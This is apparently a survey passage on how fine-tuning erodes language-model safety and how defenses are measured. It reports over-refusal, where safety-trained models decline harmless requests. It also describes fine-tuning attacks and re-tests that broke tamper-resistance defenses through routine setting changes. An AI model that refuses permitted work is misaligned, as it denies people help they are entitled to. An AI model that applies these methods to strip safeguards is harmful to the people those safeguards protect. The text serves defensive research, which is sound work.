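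Researchers should therefore report the explicit refusal rate and the unsafe rate separately, and give a graded score to the responses that comply. They should also have people check a sample of the responses, especially those the scorers disagree on, and publish the exact refusal phrases, the judge's instructions and the threshold for counting a response as harmful. In a prefilling test, the scorer should judge only what the model adds, because the prefilled text may itself be harmful, and a keyword search that covers a fixed number of characters may stop before it reaches a late refusal.

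Every condition should include the original model, the model after plain fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned with the defense, with several lengths of prefilled text. Suppose prefilling produces harmful answers 42% of the time before fine-tuning, 80% after plain fine-tuning and 45% after fine-tuning with the defense. The defense has prevented 35 of the 38 points of erosion, or 92%, but the model still gives harmful answers almost half the time. A developer could fairly claim that the defense preserved the original model's safety under prefilling, but not that the fine-tuned model is safe to deploy where users can write the start of its answers.

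## What protection costs in task performance and over-refusal

A defense can keep a model safe but make it learn the customer's task less well, lose general ability, or refuse harmless requests. Each problem needs its own test because a model can have one without the others. For instance, a model that learned nothing from the customer's data would keep all its general ability, and a medical model could pass every exam yet refuse to discuss overdoses with a nurse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) warns that papers usually summarize a defense with one headline number, which can hide other weaknesses.

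### How researchers measure the costs

If a task has one right answer, as in school mathematics, researchers count correct answers. For open-ended tasks they often use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer, with gaps allowed. If P is the share of the model's words in that sequence and R the share of the reference's words, then

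ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

The score depends on wording and may not reflect meaning. Suppose the reference is "Pay off the credit card before you invest". The answer "Invest before you pay off the credit card" gives the opposite advice but shares a five-word sequence with the eight-word reference, so it scores 0.625. "Clear expensive debts first, then buy shares" gives the right advice but scores 0.

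Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts reference answers it has not trained on. At each point, the model is given the reference answer so far and assigns a probability p to the word piece that comes next, rather than writing its own answer. The loss is the average of −log p over these pieces, so lower is better.

Many papers measure general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. To measure over-refusal, they often count how many of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest the model declines.

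### SPPFT's task scores

To test whether freezing the safety layers hurt learning, Li and colleagues compared the models' answers to 500 held-out questions with the dataset's answers. Each cell gives the score after full fine-tuning, then after SPPFT.

| Model | ROUGE-L, normal data | ROUGE-L, implicit data | ROUGE-L, backdoor data | MMLU, normal data | MMLU, implicit data | MMLU, backdoor data |
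|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.277 / 0.285 | 0.299 / 0.311 | 0.278 / 0.293 | 0.649 / 0.654 | 0.626 / 0.629 | 0.620 / 0.621 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.270 / 0.248 | 0.270 / 0.284 | 0.259 / 0.265 | 0.458 / 0.470 | 0.378 / 0.427 | 0.439 / 0.447 |
| gemma-2b-it | 0.232 / 0.240 | 0.268 / 0.304 | 0.318 / 0.315 | 0.389 / 0.384 | 0.383 / 0.382 | 0.370 / 0.377 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.318 / 0.322 | 0.267 / 0.302 | 0.310 / 0.318 | 0.671 / 0.678 | 0.681 / 0.688 | 0.645 / 0.642 |

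SPPFT scored higher than full fine-tuning on ROUGE-L in 10 of the 12 comparisons and on MMLU in 9. Where it scored lower, the largest gaps were 0.022 in ROUGE-L, for Llama-2 on normal data, and 0.005 in MMLU. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction following, SPPFT was never more than 0.3 points below full fine-tuning.

These results rule out a collapse, but they are weak evidence that the models learned the task equally well. There are no ROUGE-L scores from before fine-tuning. If the original Llama-3 already scored 0.27, full fine-tuning on normal data added only 0.007, and a defense that blocked all learning would have scored almost as well. The finance dataset also contains a lot of general conversation, much of which an aligned model can presumably handle already. A wrong interest rate or tax rule changes only a word or two in a long answer, so measuring word overlap could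 reveal answers of the wrong length or style, but probably not a modest loss of financial knowledge. A better test would ask questions that the original model gets wrong and have someone mark the answers for correctness.

Li and colleagues used refusals of harmless questions to find the safety layers, but they report no over-refusal score in their comparison of the fine-tuned models. They also report no task scores for their runs with 50 to 200 harmful examples.

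### One repair, two estimates of its cost

Lee and colleagues measured how much freezing layers slowed learning, using ordinary instructions from Alpaca with harmful examples mixed in. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B had a held-out loss of 1.942. With 5% harmful data, training every layer lowered the loss to between 1.44 and 1.53, while training with the first 18 layers frozen lowered it to between 1.52 and 1.56. Going by the midpoints, training with frozen layers kept about 88% of the improvement from training every layer. With 35% harmful data, it kept about 80%.

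Freezing the last 18 layers instead gave the lowest loss, 1.35 to 1.37 with 5% harmful data. A restriction can therefore help a model learn, perhaps by stopping it from memorizing a training set of only 100 examples. Freezing the lower layers also hurt task performance more than the comparison with unrestricted training suggests, since an equal restriction elsewhere did much better.

For the repair that deletes the largest components of a weight update, Lee and colleagues calculated how much of the task gain survived:

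gain kept = (score after repair − score before fine-tuning) / (score before repair − score before fine-tuning)

One experiment used nine adapters trained on 5%, 15% or 35% harmful data. The repair deleted from each adapter the fewest components needed to restore at least 80% of the original refusal rate. On average, the repaired models kept 28.3% of the ROUGE-L gain from fine-tuning and 97.9% of the gain in likelihood (the improvement in held-out loss). The estimated loss in task performance therefore depends heavily on which metric is used.

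Lee and colleagues accepted a repair only if its held-out loss was still better than the original model's, but they set no such condition for ROUGE-L, so the selection favored likelihood. The ROUGE-L figure also comes from only 50 written answers per model, compared with 200 reference answers for the loss. The two scores also test different things. The loss test supplies the correct preceding words for each prediction, so one poor prediction does not affect what follows. When the model writes its own answer, an unusual opening can change every later sentence. The deleted components may also have encoded the length and style of the Alpaca answers, which strongly affect word overlap. Having people read the repaired models' answers would show which estimate is closer to the customer's experience.

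### Refusals of harmless requests

A high refusal rate can be misleading. Lee and colleagues estimated the direction associated with refusal in the original Qwen2.5-14B's hidden states and added it back to the damaged model while it was running. This restored a refusal rate of 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original had refused none. Presumably the push toward refusal was strong enough to affect almost any prompt.

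Protection does not have to increase over-refusal. With 5% harmful data, the layer freeze preserved most of Llama's refusals of harmful requests, and the model refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest. Deleting the two largest components left average over-refusal across three models at 0.8%, below the original 3.5%.

Training on safety examples carries a greater risk, as Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) found with two Llama models in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They took 5,000 harmful requests disguised with role-play or hypothetical framing and had each model answer each request 64 times. They kept the requests that sometimes produced harmful answers and trained the model on the hardest half, paired with its own safe answers. In a second version, they alternated these requests with harmless ones that used the same kinds of framing, paired with helpful answers. A control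 run used the same number of ordinary harmless prompts as the first version.

| Training | Harmful rate on jailbreaks, 8B / 3B | Refusal of disguised harmless requests, 8B / 3B | Refusal of plain harmless requests, 8B / 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% / 11.8% | 32.4% / 17.6% | 4.7% / 4.1% |
| Hardest requests | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
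| Hardest requests and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |

The models had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. The control run raised such refusals far less, so the safety data caused most of the increase. Adding harmless look-alikes reduced these refusals, but both models still refused at least twice as many disguised harmless requests as before training. Gupta and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on a customer's task afterwards, so the experiment measures the side effects of strengthening safety, not of preserving it. Still, a provider who mixes safety examples into a customer's data could cause the same problem, and judging models only by their rate of harmful responses would make the most over-cautious one look best.

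Safety training can increase or reduce over-refusal, depending on the method. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning substantially increased refusals on XSTest, while training a model to work out the user's intent before answering reduced them below the original level in both Llama and GPT-4.1.

### Whether theory requires a trade-off

Chen and colleagues study how much safety and capability must conflict during fine-tuning. They define the safety gap, Gₛ, as the extra loss on the original safety data compared with a model that fits those data perfectly. The capability gap, G_f, is the same measure for the customer's data.

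They first consider safety-data mixing with substitute safety data, where λ again weights the safety loss against the task loss. For a model that minimizes the combined loss exactly, they prove, up to constant factors in the first line, that

Gₛ ≤ 1/λ + mismatch between the substitute and original safety data

G_f ≤ λ · Σₓ q(x) · KL(safe answers to x, task answers to x)

The sum covers only inputs x that occur in both the safety data and the customer's data, and q(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data. KL measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Raising λ lowers the limit on the safety gap but raises the limit on the capability gap. The substitute safety data should therefore resemble the original safety data but overlap as little as possible with the customer's task.

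The proofs assume that log-probabilities stay within a fixed bound and that the model can represent the desired answers. The second result also assumes that a single model can give the task answers to the customer's inputs and the safe answers to all other inputs.

If a provider instead keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model, the safety gap can grow by at most L · ε, where L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss changes nearby. Lu and colleagues' finding that harmfulness can rise sharply at a nearly constant distance is consistent with this bound, because L may be large, but it means the bound can be too loose to protect anyone. The matching result for capability is an improvement of at least ‖g‖² / 2L′, where g is the task gradient at the aligned weights and L′ limits how fast that gradient changes. The proof takes a step of length ‖g‖/L′, so the result holds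 only if ε is at least that large.

These results are upper limits on what a provider might lose, so they do not prove that every safer model must be less capable. If the two datasets share no inputs, the limit on the capability gap is zero for any λ, and the provider can make the penalty as strong as it likes. In a real network, a strong penalty can still reduce capability, because training on one question also changes the answers to similar questions. A sum over identical inputs leaves out this effect.

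The numerical check shows a trade-off, but it does not involve refusals. Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with GPT-4 answers, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets with five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. A lower task loss came with a higher loss on Orca. Code, which has little in common with Orca, gave the smallest capability gap, and Alpaca gave a larger one. Substitute data with GPT-4 answers preserved the fit to Orca better than the same questions with answers by an older model. These results fit the theory's account of similarity, but they concern how well a model keeps its fit to one instruction dataset while learning another.

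### Defenses that report no cost

Several defenses seem to protect safety without reducing task performance. GuardSpace's models were about two points more accurate on average than those trained with plain LoRA, and safety anchors left task scores unchanged. By contrast, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that plain LoRA gave the highest task scores, though they describe RefusalGuard's loss as modest. A defense can also do worse than plain fine-tuning on both safety and task performance. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), models protected with RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations before fine-tuning, had an average harmful score of 51.1% and a task accuracy of 40.9%, compared with 44.3% and 44.5% for plain fine-tuning.

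These reports are compatible with a trade-off between safety and task performance if it applies only to the best achievable combinations of the two. Plain fine-tuning with ordinary settings may fall short of those combinations, so a method could improve both. Restricting fine-tuning can reduce overfitting, as freezing Llama's upper layers apparently did, and GuardSpace's gain may come from its larger adapter. In other cases, protection may reduce task performance or increase refusals of harmless requests without the tests showing it, because the performance metric is insensitive or nobody counted the refusals.

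The choice of task matters too. Most of these experiments use school mathematics, film reviews or news articles, which have almost nothing in common with harmful requests. The theory predicts a larger drop in task performance for a customer such as a computer security company or a poison control center, whose staff need answers to questions that resemble the safety data. To test this, an experimenter could give the defended and plain models the same adapter size, fine-tune both on such a task, and raise the strength of the defense until the task score starts to fall.

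### Comparing defenses over their whole range

Almost every defense has a strength setting, such as the weight of a penalty, the number of frozen layers or the amount of safety data. Each setting gives one harmful rate and one task score, so plotting the results for several settings gives a curve. One method is better than another over a range of task scores if its harmful rate is lower at every score in that range.

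In this invented example, a model has 30% task accuracy and a 2% harmful rate before fine-tuning. Two methods use a penalty with the same four weights.

| Penalty weight | Method A: accuracy / harmful rate / over-refusal | Method B: accuracy / harmful rate / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defense) | 60% / 40% / 3% | 60% / 40% / 3% |
| 1 | 52% / 14% / 3% | 59% / 22% / 5% |
| 2 | 47% / 10% / 4% | 57% / 12% / 9% |
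| 4 | 41% / 7% / 4% | 53% / 6% / 25% |
| 8 | 36% / 5% / 5% | 48% / 3% / 45% |

For every setting of A, some setting of B is both safer and more accurate. For example, B with a weight of 2 beats A with a weight of 1 on both scores. At 52% accuracy, A has a harmful rate of 14%, while interpolating linearly between B's two nearest points gives about 5%. The same weight has a different effect in each method, so comparing them only at a weight of 1 would be misleading. At that weight, A prevents 68% of the erosion and B only 47%.

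A limit on over-refusal can reverse the choice between A and B. If the provider accepts an over-refusal rate of at most 10%, only B's two weakest settings qualify, and the lowest harmful rate B can then reach is 12%. A provider that also needs a harmful rate of 10% or less would have to use A and accept the loss in accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues likewise argue for comparing methods on harmful rate and over-refusal together, and they call the trade-off strictly better when training includes harmless look-alikes. In their results for the 8B model, however, the harmful rate was 2.1% after training on the hardest requests alone and 5.1% after training with the look-alikes as well, so neither version is better on both measures. A fairer comparison is with a provider who sends each request at random to either the original model or the one trained only on the hardest requests. Sending 68% of requests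 to the latter would also give a harmful rate of 5.1%, but the provider would refuse 64% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 49% for the model trained with look-alikes.

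## Seeds, sampling and model families: whether the gains repeat

Repeating a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings produces a model with a somewhat different harmful rate. A defense may therefore beat its baseline in a single run by chance, and a gain that repeats on one model may not appear on another.

### Five runs on the same data

A random seed is the number that fixes a computer's random choices. In fine-tuning, these include the order of the training examples and the starting values of an adapter. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, using five seeds for each combination. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gives 100 checkpoints. The other 50 of their 150 checkpoints appear to come from the runs in which Llama trained on its own answers.

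Safety eroded with every seed, but by different amounts. The largest gap between seeds was for Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly, from 73% to 82%, or about 40 of the 440 test requests. Comparing an undefended run at 82% with a defended run at 73% could therefore make a useless defense appear to produce a nine-point gain.

Relying on single runs may also explain why some studies disagree. Earlier papers reported both a small fall and a general rise in harmfulness with more passes. In these experiments, the harmful rate averaged over five seeds either rose or stayed at its raised level.

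### How temperature adds to the variation

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling temperature T determines how strictly it follows those scores:

probability of token t ∝ exp(score(t) / T)

At a temperature of zero (T = 0), the model always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the only two possible openings are a refusal with a score of 2 and a compliant phrase with a score of 1. The model never complies at T = 0, but complies 19% of the time at T = 0.7 and 27% at T = 1. If fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the scores from 5 to 1, compliance at T = 0.7 would rise from 0.1% to 19%, but a test at T = 0 would find no change.

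Fraser and colleagues tested each model at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature raised the average harmful rate of the Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite. The higher temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

At T = 0, nearly all the variation between runs comes from training. At T = 0.7, sampling the answers also introduces random variation, and if the two sources are independent, their variances add. For a rate near 78% on 440 fixed requests, sampling contributes a standard error of at most 2 points. The highest and lowest rates among five identical models would then typically differ by less than 5 points, so training probably accounts for much of the nine-point gap. That gap is the largest of many, so most comparisons would vary less.

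Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how sampling affects responses to individual harmful requests. He sent 876 of them to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds, and had a judge label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. Even at a temperature of 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, because GPU calculations don't always repeat exactly and the judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels.

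These changes matter less for an average. Llama-3.1-8B complied in about 6% of cases, and with 876 requests the sampling error of that rate is under one percentage point, so one answer per request is enough to estimate it. It isn't enough to identify which requests a model will answer, or to measure the risk from a user who asks again. Among the 454 model-request pairs that produced any compliance, the first compliant answer took a median of two attempts. A test that accounts for persistent users should therefore count the requests that a model answers at least once in several attempts.

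### Why more requests don't replace more seeds

If a model's true harmful rate is p and the test contains n randomly chosen requests, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 7.1 percentage points with 50 requests, 5 with 100, and 2.2 with all 520 from AdvBench. Lee and colleagues compared repairs on 50 requests. That is enough to distinguish 0% from 98%, but a ten-point difference between two repairs could easily be chance.

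A larger test gives a more precise rate for the model that the experimenter happened to train. It doesn't show what another run would have produced. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true rates across training seeds, S the number of runs, and N the total number of responses, each to a different request. The standard error of the average rate for the whole recipe is then about

√(τ²/S + p(1 − p)/N)

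The table assumes a τ of 4 points, roughly what a nine-point range among five models suggests, and a true rate of 50%.

| Training runs | Requests per run | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 520 | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 104 | 520 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 520 | 2,600 | 2.0 points |

Testing a single run on ten times as many requests barely reduces the error, which cannot fall below 4 points however many requests are used. Spreading the original 520 requests over five runs reduces it much more. The difference between a defended run and an undefended one has about 1.4 times the error of a single run, or 6.4 points with one run each and 520 requests. SPPFT's 35-point gain for Llama-3 on normal data is far too large for this kind of noise to explain.

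Repeating the fine-tuning on a single pretrained model can't reveal the variation that comes from pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates have wide margins of error.

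The most effective jailbreak also varied between models. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Developers normally release one pretraining run of each model, so even a test with thousands of jailbreak prompts measures only that run. The practical substitute for more runs of the same model is to test a defense on several separately pretrained models.

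### Two defenses under slightly different tests

Variation between runs helps a determined customer, who can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If each run has a 30% chance of breaking a defense, the chance that at least one of five independent runs breaks it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested RepNoise and TAR, which model developers apply before releasing a model's weights. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The re-tested version of TAR is meant to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from recovering knowledge about biological weapons that TAR's developers had tried to remove. They measured this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores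 about 25%, and claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues used the released models and mostly kept to attacks that the developers had said the defenses could withstand. They then changed details of the tests.

| Change | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five random seeds with the developers' own code | At two of three learning rates, the most harmful run nearly matched the undefended model | The best run exceeded 60% accuracy in all three attacks; the developers had reported about 45% for one and no recovery for the others |
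| A widely used training program in place of the developers' own | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks generally succeeded more consistently |
| Longer warm-up, then a falling learning rate | No such test | Most of the lost accuracy returned in every run |
| Chat formatting around the questions, with answers read from the full response | No such test | In the first released version, accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% |
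| Training data without the harmful content | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Text the model was meant to remember largely restored the removed knowledge |

The developers' original figures fell within the range of the five new runs. RepNoise's code had never shuffled the training data and had always picked the most probable token, so repeating that test would have given the same result without showing how much it depended on the order of the examples.

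Under the original attacks on TAR, the first training steps produced extremely large gradients and a spike in the loss, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Warming up the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30, then gradually lowering it, removed most of the spike. An attacker could therefore get past the defense with a routine adjustment for unstable training. The TAR paper had reported that a LoRA attack largely broke the defense, but did not emphasize this in its claims.

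A later version of TAR no longer revealed more knowledge when the prompt format changed, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. The original test would not have detected this side effect.

Neither defense restricts the customer's training, so these failures don't directly show that frozen layers or projected updates would fail. Layer freezing's failure on harmful data is well replicated, since Lee and colleagues saw it with all three seeds in every model. SPPFT's success on harmless data has not been checked in a similar way. Repeating it with five seeds, a second training program and a longer warm-up would take fairly little compute. Warm-up is especially relevant because it prevented most of the safety loss from fine-tuning on chat summaries in an otherwise undefended Llama-2.

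### Differences between model families

The main results for many defenses, including SPPFT and GuardSpace, come from Llama-2-7B-Chat or a few models of similar size. Llama-2 refuses unusually firmly, so losses of safety are easy to measure, but it may not be representative of other models.

At the other extreme, a model that seldom refuses has little refusal behavior to preserve. Lee and colleagues excluded Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because it explicitly refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench requests before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could lower that rate by at most 18 percentage points, and a defense that fully preserved it would still leave most requests without an explicit refusal. The model can still be useful in a test that scores harmful content. In the SPF paper, which used different requests and scoring, the model's initial harmful rate was 23.6%, so fine-tuning could still raise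 it substantially.

Counting models can exaggerate how widely a result holds. Lee and colleagues tested six, but Tulu-3 is a further-trained Llama-3.1 and two others are OLMo-2 models, so there are only four independent families. If an effect were equally likely to go either way in each family, all four would agree on a given direction with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%. Even complete agreement therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge for one of their smaller findings. This is a serious limitation when comparing defenses that differ modestly, though it matters little for refusal rates that fall from over 90% to almost zero.

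The loss of safety repeats across model families, but its size depends on the starting model. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned three aligned versions of Llama-3 on the same 100 Alpaca examples. The harmful rate reached 75.4% in Meta's own Instruct version, 85.7% in a version with light safety training and 59.6% in one with much more. They found the same trend with the Dolly dataset and with Qwen2.5.

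Side effects are less consistent. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares publicly shared fine-tuned models with their originals. On its score for avoiding excessive refusal, the Llama versions were on average 2.6 points better than their originals, while the Qwen versions were 20.1 points worse. Their developers used many different recipes, so the model family may not be the cause. Still, testing over-refusal only on Llama would not have revealed the decline in these Qwen models.

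Safe LoRA also behaves differently across models. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), it made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones, while its results on Mistral depended on the threshold used to choose where to apply the projection. A provider moving such a defense to a new model would have to choose its settings again.

### Larger, newer and reasoning models

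Recent studies still rely heavily on models from 2024. The largest model Lee and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents SafeHold, a defense for models that write code, and tests it on five models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Harmful fine-tuning lowered that model's probability of opening with a refusal from 0.86 to 0.05, and SafeHold kept it at 0.59, which prevented 67% of the loss. Across the five models, SafeHold prevented 63% to 83% of the loss. This consistency is encouraging, but the measure covers only how an answer begins, and results from models of this size may not hold for much larger ones.

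Larger models are also vulnerable. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which harmful LoRA training reduced the refusal rate to about 1% in Llama-2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. A defense that works on smaller models may not work at that size, because a larger model has more layers and more unprotected weights through which training could restore compliance.

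Reasoning models also need a different score because they write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, and that reasoning can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a judge to assess the reasoning and the answer separately, and counts a response as unsafe if either one is. Suppose 10 of 100 final answers are harmful and another 15 responses end in a refusal after harmful reasoning. Scoring only the answers gives a harmful rate of 10%, while scoring both parts gives 25%.

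A defense may also protect the wrong part of a reasoning model's response. A limit on changes to the first five tokens would cover the start of the reasoning but leave the start of the final answer almost unconstrained. Testing this would require fine-tuning a reasoning model with the limit and scoring the safety of both its reasoning and its final answer.

### SafeTuneBed and a common test

Even results on the same model are hard to compare when studies use different data. *SafeTuneBed* reviewed 24 defenses published within about a year and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets used to test no other defense.

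Their toolkit supplies seven datasets, covering sentiment, news topics, mathematics, chat summaries, database queries and general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly). Each comes in a harmless version and in versions with harmful examples from BeaverTails mixed in. A short configuration file records each experiment's model, data, defense and training settings, so other researchers can rerun it. The toolkit measures safety with AdvBench and the instructions from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), and general ability with two public benchmarks.

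The demonstration used Llama-2-7b-chat with plain LoRA, Vaccine, Lisa and Safe LoRA, but the discussion of results covers only the first three. Of these, Lisa did worst on harmless data, with rates of harmful output of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine. When 30% harmful data was mixed into Alpaca, Lisa did best, at 18.6% compared with 38.5% for the other two. A provider whose customers upload only ordinary data would therefore choose a different method from one who expects harmful data. This difference could easily have gone unnoticed if the methods had been tested in separate studies with different data.

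The common setup's keyword search counts any response that contains a word such as "illegal" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a legal warning would pass as safe. The training recipes come from earlier papers and vary widely. A mathematics run makes 50 passes over 5,000 examples in batches of five, or 50,000 steps, while an Alpaca run takes about 780. Defenses can be compared fairly on one dataset, but a difference between datasets may come from the length of training. The demonstration doesn't include SPPFT or GuardSpace, so comparing the two directly would still require adding them to the toolkit and running both on several model families.

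## Hosted fine-tuning and open weights: what the defender can enforce

Freezing layers, projecting updates and mixing in safety examples are all defenses applied during training. A company that runs the training can therefore impose them on every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without these defenses.

### Who controls each part of the process

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model and keeps it on its own servers. In the typical arrangement described in OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer supplies at least ten examples, can set the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier, and receives the name of a model to send requests to. Google's customers can also choose the adapter size, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

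| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | Defenses that depend on controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Provider | Developer until release, then the user | Methods that strengthen the model in advance (Vaccine, Booster, TAR, RSN-Tune) |
| Training data | Customer, but the provider can screen them or add to them | User | Safety-data mixing; filters (GradShield) |
| Trainable parameters | Provider, sometimes with a choice of adapter size for the customer | User | Frozen neurons and layers (SPPFT); projected updates (GuardSpace, SPF) |
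| Training recipe | Shared | User | Penalties in the loss (AsFT, safety anchors, adaptive regularization) |
| Finished weights | Provider | User | Repairs (Safe LoRA, NeST, deleting the largest components) |
| Deployment | Provider | User | SLDR's switch; BackdoorAlign's secret prefix |

Once the weights are public, the developer can rely only on the methods in the first row. Some defenses fall into two rows. *Antibody*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), first trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning needs more steps, then gives suspicious examples less weight during the customer's training. The first part would remain in a released model, but the second works only if the provider controls the fine-tuning, which Nguyen and colleagues assume it does.

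A provider that freezes layers but lets users choose the learning rate and training length should test whether freezing preserves safety when both are set to the maximum it allows.

### Services and their checks in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the self-service fine-tuning platform that researchers used for the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027.

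Google Cloud is also expanding its fine-tuning service. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announce general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash in an entry for November 20. Customers use the fine-tuned model through Google's servers. Google Cloud had previously offered the service in preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Microsoft promised that customers could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and run the resulting models until March 31, 2027. It also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for answers that a grader scores highly. In April, Microsoft (2026) extended it for the reasoning model o4-mini to at least 13 regions, and in May made it generally available for GPT-5, with restricted access. The SPPFT and GuardSpace experiments all trained on fixed example answers, so they don't show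 whether either method would work with reinforcement fine-tuning.

OpenAI and Microsoft both describe checks before and after training. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a message that OpenAI had blocked a file with "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The customer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. If that account is accurate, OpenAI screens uploads differently from the public tool, and an honest customer may have trouble finding out what to fix.

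After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many examples fail. Microsoft describes similar checks. It stops the training job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and it tests the model for harmful responses before deployment. Google's tuning guide describes an optional evaluation of qualities the customer chooses, such as fluency, rather than a safety check.

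### What the checks add to parameter protection

A test of the finished model measures its safety directly, whether any damage came from harmful data, harmless data or a poor choice of settings. It can therefore catch cases in which a frozen layer or a projector failed. Parameter protection is still useful alongside the test, because a customer whose model fails has paid for training without getting a usable result. If protection prevents most of the loss of safety, fewer honest customers will have models that fail.

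Screening uploads reduces the number of harmful examples that parameter protection has to withstand. Suppose a customer's file contains 100 harmful examples and the filter removes 90. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a frozen Llama still refused most requests after training on ten harmful examples but not after 25, so adding the filter might preserve safety when freezing alone would fail. This assumes that the ten remaining examples are no more damaging than average.

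These checks can miss harmful data or behavior, so passing them does not prove that a model is safe. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers excessive refusal, so a customer would have to test for that separately. Parameter protection works even when privacy rules or contracts prevent the provider from inspecting the data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* mentions this constraint.

Some evidence supports combining defenses. In experiments for their 2026 survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues found that a defense from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

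Shortly after the 2023 experiments, the research institute Stanford HAI warned in a policy brief that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This is true when a provider trains on any data and deploys the resulting model without checking it. But a provider that screens uploads, constrains the training and tests the result keeps several protections that a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

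### Why open weights need protection before release

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't see who trains it or on what. Any protection therefore has to be part of the released weights and survive training that the developer doesn't control. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced a method called TAR and claimed that attackers could not remove its safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning".

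*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims against an attacker who has full access to the weights and can choose any training settings. The benchmark, which grew out of SafeTuneBed, counts an attack as successful only if the model becomes more harmful and keeps most of its general ability. Without the requirement to keep general ability, the most harmful full fine-tuning run cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%.

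The benchmark has nine attacks:

- Two train on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA.
- Two train on harmful data in the same two ways.
- One trains on harmful data in several languages.
- Three are versions of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak prompt.
- One changes the model's internal representations while it is running and leaves the weights alone.

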